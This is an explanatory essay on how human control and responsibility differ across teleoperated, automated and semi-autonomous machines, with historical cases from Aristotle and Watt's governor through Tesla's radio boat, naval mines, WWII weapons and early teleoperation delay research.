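# From tools to autonomous robots: how human control and responsibility change between teleoperated, automated and semi-autonomous machines

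## What a person decides and what the machine decides

Robots, drones and driverless vehicles differ in how much of their work a person directs. A police officer may steer a tracked robot from a van, watching its camera feed and moving its arm with a joystick. A factory arm repeats a motion that a technician recorded months ago. A delivery robot gets an address and finds its own way there. In each case people made some decisions and left the rest to the machine. That division determines what a person can still change once the machine is running, and it affects who is responsible when the machine breaks something or hurts someone.

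### The control loop

Most machines that regulate themselves repeat the same cycle of measuring something, comparing it with what somebody wanted, and acting on the difference. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) gives the example of a satellite's solar panels, which are turned by a motor while a sensor measures the current they produce. A controller calculates the error, e = r − f, where r is the wanted current and f is the measured current, and turns it into a command for the motor. If the panels drift away from the sun, f falls, e grows, and the motor turns the panels until the current recovers, without anyone on the ground having to act.

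Roboticists usually shorten this to sense, decide, act, and sense again. A person can take over any part of the cycle. When the officer in the van drives the robot, its cameras sense and its motors act, but the officer does the comparing and deciding.

Loops also nest inside one another. According to Baker and colleagues, autonomy determines what to do and when, and control determines how. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner replaces only the person's direction about where and when to clean, since an ordinary vacuum cleaner already does the cleaning. An outer loop picks the next patch of carpet, and an inner loop keeps the wheels on course.

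The four main terms differ in which parts of the loop a person keeps.

In teleoperation, a person continuously controls the machine's movements from a distance. In the draft of the next edition of its robotics vocabulary, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) lists bomb disposal, space station assembly, underwater inspection and surgery as examples. The operator makes all the decisions, based on what the sensors send back, which can be very little. In *Telesystems*, a set of teaching slides, the roboticist Murphy (2019) compares working from this data to understanding a room by looking through the keyhole. Murphy also notes a small exception to the operator's full control. A remotely flown drone may have an inner control loop that keeps it stable in the air without the pilot's input.

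An automated machine carries out a procedure fixed in advance, in conditions its designers foresaw, so people make the decisions before it runs. Some automated machines sense nothing while they work. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes a factory arm that continues through a fixed sequence of motions even if the part it should pick up is missing or out of line. Others, like the solar panels, do take readings, but an engineer decided beforehand how they respond to each one.

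Autonomy means that a machine selects its own actions towards a goal, in situations that nobody specified individually. The machine runs the whole cycle, but a person still chooses the goal. The term normally covers machines that take orders. The review *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* counts a robot as fully autonomous even when a person has told it to fetch food, provided the robot handles every action itself. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* distinguishes self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without outside help, from self-directedness, the ability to choose one's own goals. The food-fetching robot is highly self-sufficient but has hardly any self-directedness.

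A semi-autonomous machine does part of a task by itself while a person keeps certain decisions, such as the choice of target. Murphy distinguishes two forms of this. In traded control, the person and the robot take turns, each handling whole phases of the job. In shared control, both contribute at the same time, typically with the person planning and the robot reacting quickly. ISO's draft uses "semi-autonomous mode" only for simultaneous control, in which the person may override the program's steering, or the program may override the person's to avoid a collision.

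Researchers disagree about where automation ends and autonomy begins. Baker and colleagues treat the two as ends of one sliding scale. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for a committee of academics concerned with robot weapons, call the definitional problems "recalcitrant". They say diplomats can use the phrase "meaningful human control" without solving these problems, and they see this as a merit of the phrase. It refers to the demand that people keep enough understanding of a machine, and enough influence over it, to answer for what it does.

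The official definitions do not help much. ISO (2021), the edition now in force, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks from current state and sensing, without human intervention. Read literally, that covers a thermostat. Mars rovers are harder to classify. According to *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation*, their operators write a program each day that contains both actions and reactions to changes in the surroundings, and the rover then runs on it for a full day. This could be called a long procedure or a short period of independence. A rough test is whether the designers could have listed in advance what the machine would do in each situation it met. They could do this in two lines for a thermostat, but not for a robot crossing unfamiliar rubble. Many machines fall in between, and people who agree about how one works can still disagree about what to call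 it.

### Three questions for any machine

Since the labels are slippery, it is often quicker to ask directly:

1. Who selects the object or the goal?
2. Who selects the action and its timing?
3. Who can stop it in time?

The choice of object is often separate from the choice of action. A person can pick the target and leave the method to the machine, or fix every movement in advance without knowing what will be in the way. Lawyers and diplomats who discuss weapons concentrate on the same two choices. ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box* takes its wording from the US Department of Defense and the Red Cross, under which a weapon is autonomous if it selects and engages targets without human intervention.

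Stopping the machine needs more care, because the words "in time" do most of the work. A person has to notice the trouble, decide what to do and send the signal, and the machine then has to come to rest. The stop is real only if

t(notice) + t(decide) + t(signal) + t(halt) < t(harm),

where the last term is the time from the first visible sign of trouble to the damage. Murphy's example of a failure is DarkStar, an unmanned American aircraft that crashed. The satellite link alone added seven seconds, the pilot's display suited engineers diagnosing a fault better than somebody flying, and Murphy concludes that even experts could not have taken control in time. On paper DarkStar had a human pilot in reserve.

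Stopping can also do harm. NIST, the US standards institute, defines an emergency stop as an operator's command that cuts power to all moving parts and overrides every other control. A drone would fall if it lost power in flight, so NIST says it may have this function only on the ground and needs a different procedure in the air. A robot arm holding a bomb poses a similar but milder problem if its gripper opens when the power is cut.

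The machine may also be able to block the person's commands. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of remotely driven ground robots, describes a "safeguarded" mode in which the operator drives but the robot checks each command and suppresses those it computes to be dangerous. Whether the operator can override the robot depends on the design. An accident investigator would want to know which design was used, since an operator who tried to reverse away from trouble and was blocked is in a very different position from one who never tried.

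The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe how much control a person has over a machine's actions. A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop can only stop an action, and a person out of the loop has no part in the actions after activation.

The difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop is clearest when the person does nothing. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review, grades farm robots on a ten-point scale. At one grade, the robot proposes an action and the human decides whether to accept it or choose something else. Two grades higher, the robot acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. If the farmer has gone to answer the phone, the first robot stands idle in the field, while the second carries out its own decision, and a record of the event would show that the farmer did not object.

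"Out of the loop" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. Murphy, like human-factors specialists, uses it for a person who is supposed to be supervising the machine but has lost track of it and must suddenly take over. A person who is officially "on the loop" can therefore be "out of the loop" in this sense.

People who are out of the loop after activation can still have some control over a machine, because they can set limits before it starts. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), proposes such limits on the types of target and the place of use, alongside human supervision. For a robot in a building, the equivalents would be a cap on the weight it may lift and an evacuated corridor with a locked door at the end.

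### One package, four arrangements

Suppose a bomb-disposal team has to remove a suspect package from a shelf in a left-luggage room, where it sits next to a harmless parcel of about the same size. The team has one robot, with tracks, cameras and an arm, and could use it in four ways.

| Arrangement | Who selects the object | Who selects the action and timing | Who can stop it in time | Who made the mistake if it lifts the wrong object |
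|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation: the operator moves each joint | The operator | The operator | The operator, if the video is live | Usually the operator; the person who briefed the operator, if the description was wrong |
| Automation: the robot replays a stored path | The programmer, who fixed a place on the shelf | The programmer; the operator chooses when to start | The operator, if watching | The programmer, if the path was wrong; the operator, if the room had changed and a check would have shown it |
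| Semi-autonomy: the operator marks the package and the robot plans the grasp | The operator | The robot, once the operator confirms | The operator, between the mark and the lift | The operator, if the mark was wrong; the developers, if the mark was right and the arm went elsewhere |
| Autonomy: the order is "clear the room" | The robot | The robot | A supervisor, if one is watching and the arm is slow enough | Disputed: the person who gave the order, the developers, or whoever approved the robot for this work |

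The teleoperated case is mostly the simplest, because one person saw the shelf, chose a parcel and closed the gripper on it. But the operator had only a narrow view of the shelf, and may have been working from someone else's incorrect description.

With the stored path, the programmer chose a point in space rather than a package, and the arm will close on whatever is there. If a cleaner has pushed the two packages along the shelf, the robot will follow its program correctly and pick up the wrong one. In that case, someone wrongly judged that the room still matched the program. ISO's vocabulary distinguishes the task programmer, who prepares the program, from the operator, who starts, monitors and stops the robot. The two may work in different organisations and never meet.

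*From Perception to Assistance* (2026) describes a system much like the semi-autonomous row, in which an operator works with Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. Once the robot has located the target, the operator raises two fingers to enter autonomous mode, then closes a fist to start. The robot lines up and makes the grasp, and the operator can take back control at any point, for example to turn a valve after the robot has gripped it. If such a system stores the mark and the confirmation, an investigator can tell after an accident whether the person chose the wrong object or the software reached for the wrong place. A software error doesn't fully clear the operator, who might have seen the arm veering off and had a few seconds to react.

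In the last row, nobody chose that parcel. The officer chose only the room by saying "clear the room", and the developers chose the training data and tests for the package-recognition software, probably without this shelf in mind. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether anyone can fairly be blamed when choices are divided this way, and that question needs its own section.

People make many of the decisions before any robot moves, whether it is teleoperated, automated or semi-autonomous. *Lessons from the Field* (2026) describes a real industrial emergency in which a team had to use a robot to pull a valve lever near a reactor that a knock could have set off. The team rehearsed on a similar valve in another building. They chose a semi-rigid rope to pull the lever because a rigid gripper would have needed exact positioning. They fixed the rope firmly to the robot's arm so that it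 could not fall and jolt the reactor. If it had fallen, an inquiry into only the operator's actions would have missed the people who chose and attached the rope.

### One machine, several categories

The four rows could all describe one robot in a single afternoon, and researchers deliberately build machines that switch between them. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* reports on a household system that people control with their eyes and with electrical signals from the brain. At the lowest setting, the user steers the robot, selects each object and commands each action. At the middle setting, the user looks at a landmark and the robot drives there by itself. At the highest, the user picks a food or drink and the robot does everything else. The answer to "who selects the action?" changes with each setting, even though the hardware is the same.

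Control sometimes switches between person and machine without anybody choosing it at that moment. *UGV-CBRN* (2024) describes a ground robot for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear accidents. If its operator sends a manual movement command, the robot drops its autonomous goal and follows the command. If the radio link fails, the robot navigates back to where it started, even if it was under direct control. It then acts autonomously while its operator can neither see nor stop it.

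Long missions also mix the categories. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University vehicle drove from Pittsburgh to San Diego, and by Murphy's figures it covered about 98% of the distance autonomously. People took over for stretches such as getting on and off the interstate. Murphy thinks it reasonable to call the trip autonomous, though not fully. But if the vehicle had hit something on a slip road, the relevant fact would have been who was steering there, not the overall percentage.

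Whether a person or the machine makes a decision depends as much on the instruction as on the machine's mode. An operator who tells the disposal robot to lift the grey package on the left has selected the object, but if the operator tells the same robot, with the same software, to clear the room, the robot makes that selection. The word "autonomous" on a data sheet describes what the machine can do, so assigning responsibility also requires knowing what someone told it to do at the time and in which mode.

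### Kinds of responsibility and the conditions for blame

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least five things, and the answers need not name the same person.

Causal responsibility is a contribution to the result and carries no judgement, so a robot or even a flat battery can have it. Moral responsibility means that someone can fairly be blamed or praised for what happened. Civil liability is a duty to compensate the person harmed. It often rests on negligence, but many legal systems also make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof that anyone was careless. Criminal responsibility exposes a person to punishment by the state and normally requires a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness, as well as the act. Under command responsibility, which comes from the law of war, a military superior can be guilty over crimes by subordinates under his or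 her effective control if the superior knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and it is not obvious that a machine can be such a subordinate.

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally to blame only if two conditions are met, both of which go back to Aristotle. The person must have known, or been in a position to know, what they were doing and what might result. They must also have had control, meaning that they could have acted otherwise and so changed the result. Most serious criminal offences require something similar, but civil liability can arise without either condition.

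A person can therefore make a mistake without deserving blame for it. An operator who marks the wrong package because the control room described the wrong one probably deserves no blame. But ignorance does not always excuse a mistake. If the operator skipped the camera check and so did not know that the packages had moved, he is to blame for skipping the check, because at that point he had both the knowledge and the control he needed. Much of the argument about who is responsible for what machines do involves looking for an earlier moment like this, when somebody could have known better and acted differently.

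With the teleoperated robot, one rarely has to trace far back to find who was responsible, since the operator who could see the shelf also held the controls. In the room-clearing case, control and knowledge tend to lie with different people. The officer who gave the order controlled whether the robot went in, but had only a loose idea of what it would pick up. The developers knew far more about how the recognition software goes wrong, but had no say in whether anyone would use it on that room.

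## Machines as tools, and the first machines to act at a distance, to 1945

The person using a tool usually knows what it does and controls it, as a carpenter does with a chisel. The habit of treating machines as tools grew out of cases like this, and most people still think of machines this way at first when one hurts someone.

### The instrument and its user

In *Politics* (about 350 BC), Aristotle divides instruments into the lifeless and the living, and counts servants among the living. A ship's pilot has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and a living one in the look-out man. In control-loop terms, the look-out senses, the pilot decides and the rudder acts. Aristotle then imagines instruments that could do their own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", like the legendary statues of Daedalus. If the shuttle could weave and the plectrum could play the lyre without a hand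 to guide them, he writes, master craftsmen would not need servants, nor masters slaves.

Aristotle wrote this passage as part of a defence of slavery, though people often quote it as a forecast of automation. He argues that some people are slaves by nature because they can follow reasoning without having it themselves, so the master only has to know what to order and the slave has to know how to do it. This claim about people is false, and Aristotle reports that some of his contemporaries rejected it. But it describes a division of work that is familiar from robots, in which one party supplies the goal and the other supplies the method. "Obeying or anticipating" also covers two different kinds of machine. A shuttle that obeys starts when the weaver tells it to, while one that anticipates might act without an order and finish a cloth the weaver didn't want.

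Aristotle classes both a ship's look-out and its rudder as instruments, but only the look-out can fail in a duty, so he can be blamed for falling asleep while the rudder cannot be blamed for jamming.

Philosophers call the modern version of this idea the instrumental view of technology. It holds that tools have no ends of their own. People choose the ends and answer for the effects, with the maker responsible for how a tool works and the user for what he does with it. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought the view correct but shallow, summarized it in 1954 as the claims that technology is a means to an end and that it is a human activity. Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, calls the view's application to harm the "User, Tool and Victim" model, in which the technology is only an intermediary between the person who acts and the person who suffers. Balogh defends human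 responsibility even for robots that learn, and St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018), in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, take a similar position on military robots.

The instrumental view is plainly right about hammers and cranes, which have no intentions. When a crane drops a girder, investigators ask whether the driver swung the load too fast, the rigger tied the sling badly, the owner skipped an inspection or the manufacturer used poor steel. Blaming the crane would be pointless, because punishment could not make it more careful, and it might let one of those people escape blame. The view does not require a single culprit. All four people may share the blame, or none may deserve any if the hook had a flaw that no reasonable inspection would have found.

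The view assumes that the user can foresee roughly what the tool will do and can steer it while it works. This is so obviously true of a hammer that the assumption is easy to miss. A crane driver has a chart of safe loads for each reach of the jib, and the hook stops when he releases the lever, so he has the knowledge and control that philosophers require for blame. If a tool keeps working after its user has let go, or responds to things the user cannot see, it takes more argument to show that the user is responsible for its effects, because somebody has to show that the user knew enough beforehand.

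### Machines that corrected themselves

On early steam engines, an attendant kept the speed steady by adjusting the steam valve by hand. In 1788 James Watt automated this with a governor, adapting a device already used in windmills. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a vertical shaft, which the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens again.

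In a simple governor the balls hang below the pivot by a height

h = g/ω²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second. The height of the balls is therefore a measurement of the speed. At 60 revolutions a minute h is about 25 cm, and at 66 it is about 20.5 cm, so a tenth more speed lifts the balls by some four centimetres, which is enough to move a valve.

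The cycle is the same as in the satellite's solar panels, except that the engineer sets the target speed through the weights and the linkage. The governor doesn't hold that speed exactly. Under a heavy load the valve must stay open wider, which requires the balls to hang lower, and they hang lower only when the engine runs more slowly. A badly proportioned governor can also overcorrect, so that the engine repeatedly speeds up and slows down. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out the conditions under which these swings die away.

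Nobody chooses the individual movements of the valve or needs to foresee them. The instrumental view still clearly applies, because the mill owner can foresee the one effect he cares about, a roughly constant speed, and can still shut off the steam. If the governor's drive belt slips off and the engine speeds up out of control until its flywheel bursts, the investigators will ask the same sort of questions as they did about the crane.

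Users could not shut off a self-propelled torpedo once they had launched it. The torpedo began as a teleoperated machine, a small explosive boat designed by Giovanni Luppis, an Austrian naval officer, that a man on shore would steer with long lines. Robert Whitehead, an English engineer working in Fiume (now Rijeka), eliminated the lines and in 1866 produced a torpedo that ran underwater on compressed air. It had to stay deep enough to hit a ship below the waterline without passing under the keel, and nobody could adjust its depth on the way.

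Whitehead's first depth gear was a plate with sea water pressing on one side and a spring on the other. Water pressure increases with depth, so if the torpedo sank too far, the plate moved inwards and tilted the horizontal fins to bring the nose up. With only this gear, the torpedo was still pointing upwards when it reached the right depth, so it overshot. In 1868 Whitehead added a pendulum that swung when the torpedo tilted, moving the same fins.

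A simplified calculation shows why the pendulum helped. Let z be the distance below the chosen depth, θ the angle at which the nose points down, and v the torpedo's speed. For small angles, z changes at the rate vθ. If the plate and the pendulum together turn the nose at the rate −az − bθ, where a and b are the strengths of their effects on the fins, then

z″ + bz′ + avz = 0,

where z′ is the rate at which z changes and z″ is the rate at which z′ changes. Without the pendulum b is zero, and the torpedo swings above and below its depth indefinitely. With it, the middle term acts as a brake and the swings shrink.

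In the 1890s torpedoes gained a gyroscope to hold their course. This was automation, because the crew still chose the target ship, the depth setting and the moment of firing, but they could not control the torpedo after launch. In October 1944 the American submarine *Tang* fired a torpedo that circled back. The captain saw it coming and ordered emergency speed, but he had no way to stop the torpedo and too little time to get clear. It hit the submarine about twenty seconds after leaving the tube.

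### Tesla's borrowed minds

Radio made it possible to control a machine at a distance without a cable. Inventors had already steered vessels through electric cables, but these limited range and speed and kept the operator in one place. Tesla's 1898 patent, *Method of and Apparatus for Controlling Mechanism of Moving Vessels or Vehicles*, replaced the cable with electrical waves. According to PBS's *A Revolutionary Demonstration*, the patent examiners were reluctant to believe the claims until they saw a working model. Tesla showed a steel boat about four feet long at Madison Square Garden that year. When someone asked for the cube root of 64, its lights flashed four times. PBS reports that some spectators thought Tesla was controlling the boat with his mind, but he was using a small box with levers.

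The signal carried very little information. In the version that Tesla patented, the operator had a switch with a handle that turned in only one direction, through four positions, and each step sent out one burst of waves. On the boat, the burst made a tube of metal grains conduct electricity, which let a clockwork mechanism advance by a quarter turn. The four steps moved the rudder to port, stopped it, moved it to starboard, and stopped it again. To turn further in the same direction, the operator moved the handle past the two intermediate positions too quickly for the steering motor to respond much.

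Every burst was the same, so a burst's effect depended on how many had arrived before it. If one was missed, the handle and the rudder would be out of step, and the rudder would keep moving while the operator believed it was still. Tesla worried about missed signals, especially when the vessel was out of sight, and wrote that a failure then "might have disastrous consequences". He claimed that his apparatus could perform thousands of operations without a miss, though that figure comes from his own patent.

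Judging by Tesla's description of the circuits, a boat that went out of range with its rudder still would have carried on under power. If it lost the signal while the rudder was moving, the rudder would have turned to its limit and tripped a contact that cut off the propeller. Whether a lost boat stopped would therefore have depended on the position of the operator's handle when the signal was lost. Tesla also thought that one operator could direct fifty or a hundred boats by tuning each to its own signal. The operator would presumably have had to let most of them run unattended while steering one.

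When the link works, though, the boat fits the instrumental view well. In *The Problem Of Increasing Human Energy*, a 1900 essay for the *Century Magazine*, Tesla compared the boat to "a blindfolded person obeying directions received through the ear". He wrote that the automatons he had built so far had "borrowed minds", because each was merely part of the distant operator, who supplied the judgement.

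Tesla promised to build another kind of machine, which would have its "own mind". Left to itself, it would respond to whatever affected its sensors. It would follow a course laid out for it or obey orders given far in advance, distinguish what it ought to do from what it ought not, and record impressions that changed its later behaviour. Whitehead's torpedo could already follow a course laid out in advance, and it did not need a mind to do so. A machine that changes its behaviour as it gains experience is a much bigger step, since the person who sends it out may not know what it has learned. Tesla was confident partly because he had decided, after years of observing himself, that he too was an automaton that only responded to outside stimuli. *Science and Fiction*, a July 1900 review reproduced on the archive site Tesla Universe, was less favourable and described the essay as praising inventions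 that Tesla "expects to make".

Tesla changed his mind between the two texts about how such machines would bring peace. In the patent he expected the boat's "certain and unlimited destructiveness" to keep nations from fighting. By 1900 he had decided that destructive weapons only encourage people to invent more, and he hoped instead that peace would come from machines fighting one another while the nations watched. He dismissed critics who warned that an enemy might interfere with the signals. He did not discuss in either text the possibility that the machine might attack the wrong target.

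### A time limit for drifting mines

A contact mine explodes when any ship's hull touches it, and it needs no operator or course. Both sides laid large numbers of mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and some broke loose and drifted into shipping lanes. China was neutral in the war, but at the 1907 peace conference in The Hague its delegate said that mines had killed five or six hundred of his countrymen going about peaceful business at sea.

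The delegates thought they could not ban these mines, so they regulated them. Hague Convention VIII was signed on 18 October 1907 and entered into force on 26 January 1910, according to the National Security Archive's *Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). Article 1, in the text published by the US State Department, bans unanchored contact mines unless their design makes them harmless within an hour of the minelayer giving up control of them.

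This rule is an early legal response to a weapon that acts after its user has left. Once the minelayer sails away, nobody can stop the mine if a fishing boat approaches, so the designer has to build in a way to stop it. The time limit also limits how far the mine can drift while it is dangerous. In a two-knot current, it drifts less than four kilometres in an hour, and the person laying it can check a chart to see what lies within that distance. He still cannot know which ship will hit it, but he can know which waters are dangerous and for how long. The rule therefore gives him back some of the foresight on which the instrumental view relies.

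The delegates set much looser rules for anchored mines. These had to become harmless only if they broke loose, and otherwise states promised to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time. A state that stopped watching a minefield it had laid had to notify shipowners of the danger zone, but only as soon as military needs allowed. States without suitable mines undertook to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The delegates also banned mining an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, but a government could avoid the ban by claiming a second purpose.

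The largest gap was in Article 7, under which the convention applied only if every belligerent was a party to it. Haines (2014), in *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since. It also covers only mines that explode on contact, and by 1939 Germany was laying mines that responded to a ship's magnetism. Even so, Plotnikov, in *International Law on Naval Mines*, still treats the convention, together with customary law (rules that states follow as binding without a treaty), as the basis of the rules on mines that affect Ukraine.

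### Three weapons of the Second World War

By 1945 Germany had used a wire-guided demolition vehicle, a flying bomb on a preset course and a torpedo that steered towards sound. All three carried explosives to places where no German soldier had to go, but their users had very different kinds of control over them.

| Weapon | Who selects the object | Who selects the action and timing | Who can stop it in time |
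|---|---|---|---|
| Goliath, from 1942 | The operator | The operator | The operator, until detonation, if the cable holds |
| V-1, from 1944 | Planners choose a city; nobody chooses the building | The launch crew, through settings made before take-off | Nobody on the launching side |
| Acoustic homing torpedo, from 1943 | The crew picks a ship, but the torpedo may turn towards another | The crew fires; the torpedo then steers itself | Nobody on the launching side |

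The Goliath was a knee-high tracked vehicle carrying at least 60 kg of explosive. Its operator steered it with a joystick through some 650 metres of cable, in which two strands carried the steering signals and a third set off the charge. It had no camera, so the operator had to stay close enough to watch it. During the Warsaw Uprising of 1944, Polish fighters learned to cut the cable so that the operator could not fire the charge. Losing control therefore made the Goliath much less dangerous, which is roughly what the delegates of 1907 had wanted from drifting mines. Responsibility for the Goliath's actions worked much as it does for a hand tool. If it blew up the wrong house, the operator had driven it there and set off the charge, though he may have been following someone else's directions.

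The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft carrying about 850 kg of explosive. Gyroscopes and a compass held its heading, and a pressure gauge held its height. A small propeller in the nose turned a counter, and when the count reached the number the crew had set, the controls put the aircraft into a dive. Since the counter measured distance through the air and not over the ground, the crew had to allow for the wind. On a 200 km flight, a heading error of one degree moved the impact point by about 3.5 km.

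The crew launching a V-1 could aim it at London but not at a particular target within the city, and they could not steer or stop it after launch. They did not know which street it would hit, but they knew that people lived on all of them. They could foresee its effects well enough to be responsible for them.

The Germans tried to correct their aim between launches, partly by using agents' reports of where the V-1s had landed. British intelligence controlled some of these agents and had them send misleading reports so that the Germans would shorten the range and more bombs would fall short of central London. Historians disagree about how much difference this made. Each V-1 corrected its own heading, but the feedback loop that corrected the aim relied on people, which allowed the British to falsify some of the measurements.

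The acoustic torpedo corrected its own aim. The German navy introduced the T5 in September 1943, mainly for use against convoy escorts. After the torpedo had run straight for a few hundred metres, microphones in its nose compared the propeller noise from each side, and the rudder turned it towards the louder side. The mechanism was no more intelligent than Whitehead's plate, which responded to water pressure in a similar way. But a depth error only makes a torpedo run too high or too low, whereas a change in the noise could send the T5 towards a different ship.

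The Allies soon exploited the T5's homing on sound by towing noisemakers behind their escorts, which drew the torpedoes away. A T5 could also home on the submarine that had fired it, so U-boat crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after launch. Even so, T5s may have sunk one or two U-boats. The crew knew the rule that the torpedo followed, but not which sounds it would detect. If an escort slowed as a hospital ship passed nearby, the torpedo could turn towards the hospital ship, though nobody had aimed at it and nothing in the mechanism had failed.

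The 1907 convention was little help here. Article 1 covered torpedoes as well as mines, and required torpedoes to become harmless once they had "missed their mark". That wording works for a Whitehead torpedo, whose mark is the ship that somebody aimed at. If a T5 turned from the escort to the hospital ship and sank it, a lawyer would have to decide whether the torpedo had missed its mark or whether the hospital ship had become its mark. Later homing missiles and loitering drones would make this question more pressing.

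A defender of the instrumental view could still answer that the captain chose to release a noise-seeking weapon and had to consider what else nearby was making noise. That answer seems sufficient if only enemy warships were within range. In crowded waters, it depends on what he could have known about the other ships, which is harder to establish afterwards than where he aimed the torpedo tube. In practice, the courts looked further up the chain of command. The Nuremberg tribunal, which judged the former U-boat commander Karl Dönitz in 1946, examined his orders about which ships to sink and whether to rescue survivors.

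## Teleoperation, signal delay and supervisory control, 1945 to 1978

The wartime atomic programme left American laboratories with radioactive material that chemists had to cut, weigh and pour but could not go near. Raymond Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory outside Chicago, built mechanical arms that let them do this work from behind a shielding wall. Operators could use the arms to unscrew a lid, whereas the operator of a Goliath demolition vehicle could only steer it and set off its charge.

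### Copying the hand

In the first models, from the late 1940s, the chemist stood outside the sealed "hot cell", looked in through a thick window and held a handle on the "master" arm. Metal tapes and cables ran from its joints across the wall to a second arm, the "slave", which repeated each movement inside. The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*, describes these machines as pantographs, after the jointed frame that draughtsmen use to copy a drawing. The linkage also transmitted force back to the handle, so if the gripper met the bench, the handle stopped and the chemist felt the contact.

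Goertz later replaced the tapes with electric motors, which had to recreate this feeling artificially. One method compares the positions of the two arms. If x_m is the position of the master and x_s that of the slave, the motors apply a force

F = k(x_m − x_s),

where k is a stiffness that the engineer chooses. The force pushes the slave forwards and the handle backwards. In free air the slave keeps up, the difference stays near zero and the handle moves easily. When the slave hits the bench it stops while the hand goes on, and the resistance grows with every further millimetre. Once wires carried the signals and television replaced the window, the operator could sit at any distance from the work.

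The operator chooses the object, the path, the speed and the moment to let go, and can stop the arm by holding still. But the operator feels less than someone holding real tongs. Force feedback conveys the overall force on the arm but not the pattern of pressure on the fingertips, which is how people notice that a glass is slipping. Some forty years after Goertz's first arms, Sheridan wrote that engineers had touch sensors but still could not reproduce the readings on the skin of the operator's hand. Engineers had more success displaying the readings on a screen.

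Television removes most depth cues and all peripheral vision. According to Sheridan, operators also easily lose track of where the remote arm is and which way it is moving, particularly with a joystick, whose position does not match the arm's. A low-bandwidth link, which carries little information per second, makes the picture coarse or slow to refresh.

These losses mostly reduce what the operator knows and leave his control intact. If he moves the arm and knocks over a bottle just outside the camera's view, whoever placed the camera may deserve more of the blame than he does.

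### Why delay breaks the loop

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth sees the result of a command about 2.6 seconds after giving it. This delay makes continuous control almost impossible.

Suppose the operator closes the gap g between a gripper and a block by moving at a speed proportional to the gap he sees, and the picture is τ seconds out of date. Then

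g′(t) = −k·g(t − τ),

where g′ is the rate at which the gap changes and k (a different constant from the stiffness above) measures how briskly he corrects. With no delay the gap shrinks smoothly to nothing. With a delay, he keeps moving towards a block that the gripper has already reached, because the picture still shows a gap. The gripper overshoots if kτ is more than about 0.37, and if kτ exceeds π/2, or about 1.57, each overshoot is bigger than the last. An operator who corrects briskly, with k = 2 per second, starts to overshoot at a delay of about 0.2 seconds and loses control entirely at about 0.8. To avoid overshooting on the Moon, he would have to correct about fourteen times more gently.

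This equation leaves out people's ability to remember what they have just done and allow for it. Even with that ability, they do badly if they try to keep moving.

Delayed force feedback is worse than a delayed picture. The handle pushes the operator's hand in response to a contact that happened seconds earlier, and the resulting hand movement is sent as a new command. An operator can choose to ignore an old picture but cannot easily ignore a push on the hand. Sheridan reports that continuous force feedback to the controlling hand fails under delay both in theory and in experiments.

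### Move and wait

In the early 1960s William Ferrell, a doctoral student of Sheridan's at MIT, tested how people respond to signal delay. His simple manipulator could only move in two directions and grasp. In one experiment he ran with Sheridan, people used it to pick up a small block with no delay and with delays of 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds.

*Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) reported that most operators found the same solution to the delay without instruction. They moved as far as they dared, stopped, waited for the picture to catch up, and then moved again. Ferrell called this "move-and-wait". Each move is open-loop, meaning that the operator gets no feedback while making it.

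The strategy makes the time for a task predictable. In simplified form, Ferrell's relation is

T = T₀ + N(t_d + t_r),

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of waits, t_d is the round-trip delay and t_r is the operator's reaction time, which Ferrell and Sheridan set at 0.2 seconds. Ferrell could estimate N from trials without any delay, by counting the open-loop moves that the task needed. He also found that N rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the distance moved divided by the permitted error at the end. Halving the permitted error from 8 mm to 4 mm therefore adds about as many waits as halving it again to 2 mm.

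If a task on the Moon needs 20 separate moves, with a 2.6-second wait after each, the waits add at least 52 seconds, or 56 with reaction times. A task of this kind that takes 15 seconds in a laboratory would take over a minute on the Moon, and the operator would spend most of that time watching a motionless arm. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, put the round trip through a relay satellite at five to six seconds, which would bring the total wait to between 100 and 120 seconds.

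Ferrell's manipulator was rudimentary, so his result might not have held for a real one. Black, another of Sheridan's students, repeated the test with an Argonne E-2, an electric master-slave arm with all six directions of movement, and switched off its force feedback. He produced the delay with two video recorders. The first recorded the camera's picture, and the tape ran 26.25 inches to the second, which played it back. At 7.5 inches per second, the picture arrived 3.5 seconds late.

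Three subjects stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate with a hole in it over a peg. Delay made the tasks take roughly ten times as long, though Black considered that factor a coincidence of the delay he had chosen. Completion time again rose linearly with the number of waits. The sample was small, but the agreement with Ferrell's results on such a different arm is good evidence that the relation is general.

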